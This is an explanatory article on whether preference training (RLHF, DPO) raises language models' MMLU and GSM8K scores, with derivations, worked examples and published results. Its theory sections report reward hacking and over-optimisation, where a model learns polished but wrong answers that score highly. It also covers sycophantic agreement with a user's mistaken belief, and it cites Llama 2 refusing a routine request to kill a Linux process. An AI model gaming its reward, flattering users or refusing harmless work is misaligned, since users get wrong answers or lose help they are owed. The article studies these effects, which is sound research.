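# Does training language models on human preferences raise their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, and is that the same as making them more helpful?

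## What is measured and how preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022. Some later methods use the same kind of comparisons without a second model, and the term "preference training" covers both these methods and RLHF.

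Much of the evidence on the effects of preference training comes from tests that don't measure people's preferences. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. A script marks both against an answer key, so they measure how often a model is right. Preference training aims to increase how often people prefer the model's answer to another model's. The questions are whether this training also makes the model right more often and, if it does, whether the model has become more helpful or only better at exams.

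An invented problem in the style of GSM8K shows how a person can prefer the answer that scores lower. A bakery packs muffins six to a box. It fills 14 boxes on Saturday and 9 on Sunday, then sells all but 11 of the muffins at $2 each. How much money does it make? One answer is curt but correct, and reads "23 × 6 = 138, less 11 is 127, so $254." Another opens with "Happy to help!", explains that 14 and 9 make 23 boxes, puts 128 muffins in them, subtracts the 11 left over to get 117, and arrives at $234, then offers to work out the profit as well. Its only error is the multiplication. A marking script gives the first answer a point and the second nothing. A person who redoes the multiplication will also judge the first answer correct, but someone who skims may well pick the second, which is friendlier and easier to follow.

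### MMLU and GSM8K

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built MMLU to measure the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where available and an educated guess elsewhere. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 43.9%.

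The original MMLU scoring procedure takes the model's answer from probabilities, without having the model write anything. The prompt contains up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". The script then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token (a word or a piece of one) and counts the most probable letter as the answer. Preference training works on whole written answers, but courtesy, length and clear explanation earn no points on a test scored this way. Preference training can therefore change the score only by shifting those four probabilities as a side effect.

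The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that evaluations of models past pretraining generally switched to generated answers in about 2024. The model writes out some reasoning, and a script extracts the final letter and compares it with the key. An answer in an unexpected format can then be marked wrong.

GSM8K has always scored answers that the model generates. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes about 8,500 problems that human workers wrote for OpenAI, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that breaks them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure for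 invalid questions, 42%. But the chart behind that figure plots precision at fifty items, apparently ones that a statistical screen had already flagged as suspect, so it is not an error rate for the whole test.

The GSM8K script checks only the final number, so a solution with mistakes in its steps still passes if the answer is right. But writing out the steps, now called a chain of thought, helps the model reach the right answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give the final answer directly, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Preference training could plausibly raise GSM8K scores because raters who like to see the working might teach a model to show it.

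Small score differences on either test mean little. With 1,000 problems and a true score of 80%, random selection of problems gives a GSM8K score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. For MMLU, with 14,079 test questions and a true score of 70%, it is about 0.4. Differences in prompts and settings add more noise to comparisons between companies, and Lambert's rule of thumb is to ignore a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases.

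Both tests are now too easy for the best models. On MMLU, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024, which is above the estimate for experts. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on good synthetic practice problems. A little mathematics in the training data can raise GSM8K scores so much that it is risky to credit a change in them to preference training.

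*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the highest score yet observed. Nearly half of the 60 tests examined were saturated, and older tests were more likely to be. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) says that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, but notes that a company may also drop a test because of cost or positioning.

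Harder tests of knowledge have replaced MMLU. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) names MMLU-Pro, the expert science questions of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions no model tried on them had answered correctly at release. For mathematics, Lambert lists recent AIME contests and FrontierMath, and for practical work SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench and GDPval. Some of these newer tests also no longer separate the best models well. In May 2026, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that the top five models were only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench, compared with 9.1 on GPQA and 26.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU and GSM8K still serve a narrower purpose, comparing a model before and after a stage of training. This works best with smaller models, whose scores have room to rise or fall.

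### Measuring what people prefer

Helpfulness has no answer key, so researchers ask people which answers they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this approach with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Its main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which hired labellers preferred a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. Labellers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of the time against GPT-3 of the same size and 71% when that GPT-3 had a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt, so a win rate depends on the baseline as well as the model being tested.

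The labellers' standard for "better" was not entirely stable. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. They were judging responses to other people's requests, so they had to guess what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The requests were mostly unlike exam questions. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which public test sets favour.

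The best-known public measure is the Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers side by side from unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people in the first nine months, with conversations averaging only 1.3 turns. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the count had passed 3 million votes by April 2025.

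Votes on pairs do not make a ranking by themselves, because each model meets different opponents. Chiang and colleagues first used Elo ratings, as in chess, and then changed to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 because it gives better statistical estimates. It assigns each model a strength and supposes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the strengths are equal, each model has a probability of one half of being preferred. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so adding 100 to every model's strength would not change them.

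The site publishes these strengths on a scale like that used for chess ratings, where a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. On this scale, a 24-point gap means that the higher-ranked model wins about 53 of every 100 votes between the two, excluding ties. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other. The digest also notes that the votes record users' subjective preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

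Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the rater instead. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, uses a strong model such as GPT-4 as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, found that strong judge models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and reports a win rate.

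In early versions of AlpacaEval, a model could win more often by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is what the regression predicts with the length difference set to zero. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. However, this correlation only measures agreement on the order of whole models, and a judge could get that order right while missing many multiplication errors.

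### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

An intrinsic evaluation measures how well a system meets its training objective. For preference training, that means the score from the reward model (the "second model" of the opening paragraph) or the reward model's accuracy in predicting new human choices. An extrinsic evaluation, such as MMLU or GSM8K, uses a test from outside the training objective. Human votes on new prompts fall between the two, because they aren't used directly in training but the reward model is trained to predict such votes.

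The pairing of RLHF with these two tests goes back to the abstract of a position paper by Lambert and Calandra (2023). *The Alignment Ceiling* describes RLHF as collecting preference data, training a reward model on it, and optimising a language model against that reward "for extrinsic evaluation metrics (e.g. MMLU, GSM8k)". It does not define "extrinsic". RLHF optimises the reward, not the exam scores, though a quick reading of that sentence could suggest otherwise. Developers hope that the scores will rise as a result, but Lambert and Calandra argue that nobody should assume they will, a problem they call objective mismatch. They also count human preferences on evaluation prompts and the verdicts of LLM judges as downstream measures, so the problem applies even to a developer who cares only about human votes.

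### The pipeline, step by step

A base model, which has only been pretrained, mostly just continues text. In an example from Lambert's RLHF Book, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training that same model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model already had the fact, and the further training changed the form of the answer.

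Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. In the InstructGPT project, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining. They made 16 passes over this data. The model was overfitting after one pass by the usual statistical criterion, but further passes kept improving its reward scores and human ratings.

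Next come the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs train the reward model. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with the output layer removed, and in place of the next word it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training minimises this loss:

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

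Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $D$, the collection of comparisons. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with two answers in place of two chatbots. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

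This formula has no term for correctness. If labellers pick the cheerful answer of $234, minimising the loss pushes its score above that of the curt answer of $254. If they check the sum and pick $254 instead, that answer's score is pushed higher. The reward model also predicts labellers' choices imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

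In the third step the language model itself trains against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly adapted notation is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

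Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a pool of prompts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

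Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from those answers may produce others that score high but that no human would endorse. Second, without the penalty, the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It draws a prompt from a set (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the policy writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token. It then compares the result with a running estimate of the expected reward, and makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and the others less so. "Proximal" refers to a cap on how far each update can go. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Ouyang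 and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage, to limit the drop in performance they saw on public test sets.

The objective has an exact solution on paper, and it makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$\pi^*$ is the best possible policy for a reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives the curt, correct muffin answer 60% of the time and the friendly, wrong one 40%, and the reward model scores the friendly one higher by 1. The wrong answer's share rises to 52% with $\beta = 2$ and to 83% with $\beta = 0.5$. If the reward model had scored the correct answer higher by 1 instead, accuracy would have gone up. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability under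 $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They turn the last formula around, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, and in that difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

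$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the reward that the policy implies for an answer, leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt. Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, each measured against the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training, so it takes much less compute than PPO. But it learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by another model, while PPO learns from scores on the policy's current answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion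 parameters, and did not measure its effect on MMLU or GSM8K.

Many current models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates from the Tülu 3 project of 2024. RLVR bases the reward on checking the model's answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and does not use human preferences. If a released model has had both preference training and RLVR, either may be responsible for its GSM8K score.

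## Theory: when a higher preference score raises or lowers accuracy

Like the reward-model loss, the KL-penalised objective has no term for correctness. But its exact solution sets the probability of every answer, right or wrong, so it determines accuracy on the prompts used in training.

### The optimum and the covariance rule

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. To see why, solve for the reward, as DPO does, and substitute $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

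$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

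Now let $g(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that accuracy is the average of $g$. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of the push. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, differentiate the average with respect to this strength and get

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g, r)$$

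At $\lambda = 0$ the policy is the reference model, so a small increase in $\lambda$ changes accuracy by about $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r)/\beta$. This is positive if correct answers tend to get higher rewards than wrong ones. The same approximation applies to any other measure in place of $g$. If that measure is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Mean reward at the optimum is therefore never below its starting value, whether accuracy rises or falls.

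Since $g$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the mean rewards of correct and wrong answers, where $p$ is the starting accuracy. $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%, so training can raise or lower accuracy only slightly on a question the model nearly always gets right. The gap is between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model that gives equally high scores to every answer to an easy question does not improve accuracy.

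For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives four kinds of answer to a question, with the probabilities in the second column.

| Answer | Reference model | Explanation earns 1 point | Explanation and correctness earn 1 point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | 30% | 14.8% | 20.7% |
| Correct, explained | 30% | 40.2% | 56.2% |
| Wrong, explained | 30% | 40.2% | 20.7% |
| Wrong, terse | 10% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
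| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **54.9%** | **76.8%** |

When only an explanation earns a point, mean reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while accuracy falls by five percentage points. Accuracy falls because three quarters of the wrong answers come with an explanation, but only half of the correct ones do. The gap in mean reward between correct and wrong answers is −0.25 and the covariance is −0.06, so the rule for a slight push predicts a fall of six points. This can happen without any malfunction in training. If the reward reflects what people want, they now like the answers better even though more of them are wrong.

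When correctness earns a further point, accuracy rises to about 77%. Only about 0.21 points, a fifth of what explanation earns, would be enough to keep accuracy from falling below 60%. Raters can therefore care far more about presentation than correctness without lowering accuracy, as long as they give correctness enough weight to offset the model's tendency to explain its wrong answers more often than its correct ones.

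Shapira and colleagues tested whether the rule predicts the direction of change in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As $n$ grew, agreement with the error became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others, as the rule predicts. MMLU and GSM8K questions don't include a wrong suggestion from a user, so the 30–40% figure does not apply to them.

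### Why more pressure can reverse the effect

The reference model's covariance describes only the first small step. After that, the slope is the covariance under the current policy, and it can change sign. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and each correct answer scores 1. Nearly all its wrong answers score 0, but one answer in a hundred is polished, confident and wrong, and scores 3.

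| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.87 |
| 0.33 | 13% | 2.73 |

At first, accuracy rises because the many ordinary wrong answers become less likely. But the weight on the polished answer grows as $e^{3/\beta}$, compared with $e^{1/\beta}$ for a correct one, so the polished answer eventually dominates. A developer watching the reward would see it improve throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a soft version of best-of-$n$, true quality peaks where its covariance with the proxy score reaches zero. Other patterns are possible. In some of the paper's trials, true quality fell from the start as the proxy score rose, so the best choice was not to optimise at all.

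Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured curves of this kind. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, stood in for the labellers. It labelled pairs of answers, and those labels trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

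$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the second at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

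In these experiments the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold score predicts human preference, and nobody checked the answers against a key. The curves therefore show that too much optimisation can make a model worse at pleasing people, which is what it was trained to do. They do not show where accuracy peaks, which could be before or after preference does.

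Random rating errors alone would not cause the decline. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. When the true score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation, where a policy exploited its reward by making cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

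Too much DPO does similar damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the PPO formula fitted win rates for DPO and related methods well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem.

Gains from more preference data grow slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. If the ceiling were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experiments closely over that range of $M$, even when random noise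 had flipped a third of the labels. They tested it by selecting and reweighting ready-made answers from a fixed model, and did not train a policy.

A better reward model can postpone a reversal, but in general it can't rule one out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Preference and correctness rank some policies differently, and neither is constant, so whether a higher preference score lowers accuracy depends on which policies training reaches.

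### Prompts that were not in the training data

The derivation treats each prompt separately, as if training could directly set the probability of each answer. But most exam questions don't appear in preference data, and a model's answers to those change only because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for this effect, drawing on earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After one small training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities of the next token on another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

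$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

$\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the training example gives to the model's output on $x$. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much parameter changes that alter the output on $x$ also alter the output on $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the result into log-probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is zero, the formula gives no change on $x'$. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, so an early measurement should remain useful.

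Nobody scored an answer to the exam question, so the reward on that question plays no part in this. Suppose that raters reward detailed explanations of history, and the model starts explaining its answers to arithmetic problems too. The effect on its arithmetic score then depends on whether explained answers to arithmetic problems are right more often than terse ones. The raters' views on history only determined which habit spread.

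Training can also miss the ideal optimum even on the prompts it includes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of rejected answers also lowers the probability of preferred ones. The lost probability must go to other answers, which no rater has compared. The covariance rule does not cover this case because it assumes training reaches $\pi^*$.

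### Three links of objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra divide objective mismatch into three links between parts of the process.

- **Reward model and policy.** Training may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of extracting the useful information in it. They put over-optimisation here and consider this link the most open to engineering fixes.
- **Reward model and evaluation.** The preferences in the data may not match what the finished model is for. Reward models typically predict 60–75% of held-out choices, and Lambert and Calandra want to know what accounts for the rest.
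- **Policy and evaluation.** Optimisation may damage abilities that the base model already had. They think this link contributes least to the mismatch, though it is the easiest place to see signs of it.

The second link alone explains the fall from 60% to 55% in the worked example. The policy there was the exact optimum, so the optimiser introduced no error, but the reward favoured a trait that was more common among wrong answers. Over-optimisation is harder to assign to one link. In the example with the polished wrong answer, the optimiser was again perfect, and the error was in the score of one rare answer, which a better optimiser would only have found sooner.

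Lambert and Calandra's low ranking of the third link is plausible for chat, where the test prompts resemble the training prompts. It is less convincing for MMLU, because few preference prompts look like a multiple-choice law question, so most of any change in the MMLU score has to come through shared parameters. They offer no measurements that would settle the ranking. Their scheme is useful for locating a fault, but predicting whether a score will go up or down requires the covariance.

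A mismatch can also leave benchmark scores unchanged. Lambert and Calandra cite the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. A model could refuse such requests without its GSM8K score falling.

### A geometric account of the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of ability on other tasks that comes with preference training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical definition, with safety as the goal of training. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space, $v$, and an ability such as arithmetic to another, $c$, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. Training shifts the representation by at most a distance $B$, which the KL penalty limits. The largest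 safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given change in ability $\Delta_C$ is then

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Young calls $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$ the tax rate. When $\alpha$ is 60°, $\tau$ is 0.25, and training can achieve $\sqrt{1-\tau}$, or 87%, of the maximum safety gain without changing ability. Each ability has its own angle, so one form of training could lower GSM8K scores without changing MMLU scores.

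Young's tax rate, $\tau$, does not show whether ability rises or falls, because squaring the cosine discards its sign. At $\alpha = 0$, the equation reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and ability rise together, although Young describes this as the hard case, in which any gain in safety lowers ability. A one-for-one loss requires an angle of 180°, where $\tau$ is also 1. Similarly, pushing straight along $v$ with $B = 1$ changes ability by +0.5 at 60° and by −0.5 at 120°, but $\tau$ is 0.25 both times. Young does derive a "negative tax" for targets that point partly in the same direction as safety, but predicting a loss or a gain requires the sign of the cosine, which plays the same role here as the sign of the covariance in the earlier derivation.

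The more original part of Young's theory predicts how overlap between directions changes with model size. Some overlap arises only because a model has to fit many features into limited dimensions, and it should shrink as models get wider. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves should remain. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation. Plotting each task's loss against model size would distinguish the two kinds of overlap, but Young reports no such experiment and says that the theory's agreement with earlier findings is not evidence for it. The theory also holds only for small changes to a model, and applying it to helpfulness would require replacing the safety direction with a "preference direction".

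### Elicitation or new knowledge

If preference training raises a score, it may have taught the model something new, or it may have got the model to use an ability it already had, which is called elicitation. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests elicitation, since it only reweights answers that the reference model already gives. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a reward advantage of $6.9\beta$ over the alternatives to reach even odds. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning mainly amplifies feature directions the model already has, though it was studying how to choose training data for specialised fields.

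The amount of information in the labels also limits how much a model can learn from them. Ranking nine answers, the most for any InstructGPT prompt, provides at most $\log_2(9!)$, or about 18.5 bits. Over the project's 33,000 or so prompts, that is at most 76 kilobytes. This limit does not apply to the text of the answers. If a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, as often happens with DPO, they may well contain facts new to the model being trained.

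For GSM8K, elicitation predicts a gain when raters prefer answers that show working and the model doesn't always show it. Suppose a model shows its working half the time, and gets 70% of problems right when it does and 30% when it gives a bare answer. A reward of 1 point for working, with nothing for correctness and $\beta = 1$, raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. The same reward lowered accuracy in the first worked example, where explained answers were right less often than terse ones. Here it can't raise accuracy above 70%, and it produces no gain if the model already shows its working every time or if the solved examples in the test prompt get it to do so. Any further improvement requires a reward that favors correct working over incorrect working.

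For MMLU, elicitation predicts little change. Preference training cannot elicit a fact the model never learned, and raters' preference for clear explanations does not favour option B over option C. When the answer is taken from the probabilities of the four letters, a shift in those probabilities matters only if it changes which letter ranks first, which is likely only where two letters were nearly tied. If the model writes out its reasoning before choosing, scores should rise in subjects that need calculation, for the same reason as on GSM8K, and stay roughly the same in subjects that need recall.

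If preference training taught new facts, MMLU scores would rise in the subjects that the preference data covers, including on questions that only require recall. GSM8K scores would rise only if the data contained mathematics, and the gain would remain when the test prompt already asked the model to show its working.

Another way to tell elicitation from new knowledge is to give the model many attempts at each problem. Elicitation should raise first-attempt accuracy but add few problems to those the model can solve at least once in a hundred tries, whereas new knowledge should increase both.

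## Scores before and after preference training, as published by model developers

The early before-and-after comparisons mostly showed losses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported neither MMLU nor GSM8K, but they ran a battery of public language tests on GPT-3 and on the models they trained from it. Plain RLHF lowered several of the scores, and the paper singles out four tests. SQuAD v2 asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage can't answer. DROP needs counting or arithmetic on figures in a passage. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and the fourth test is translation from French into English. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included solved examples:

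| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF (PPO) | RLHF with pretraining text (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
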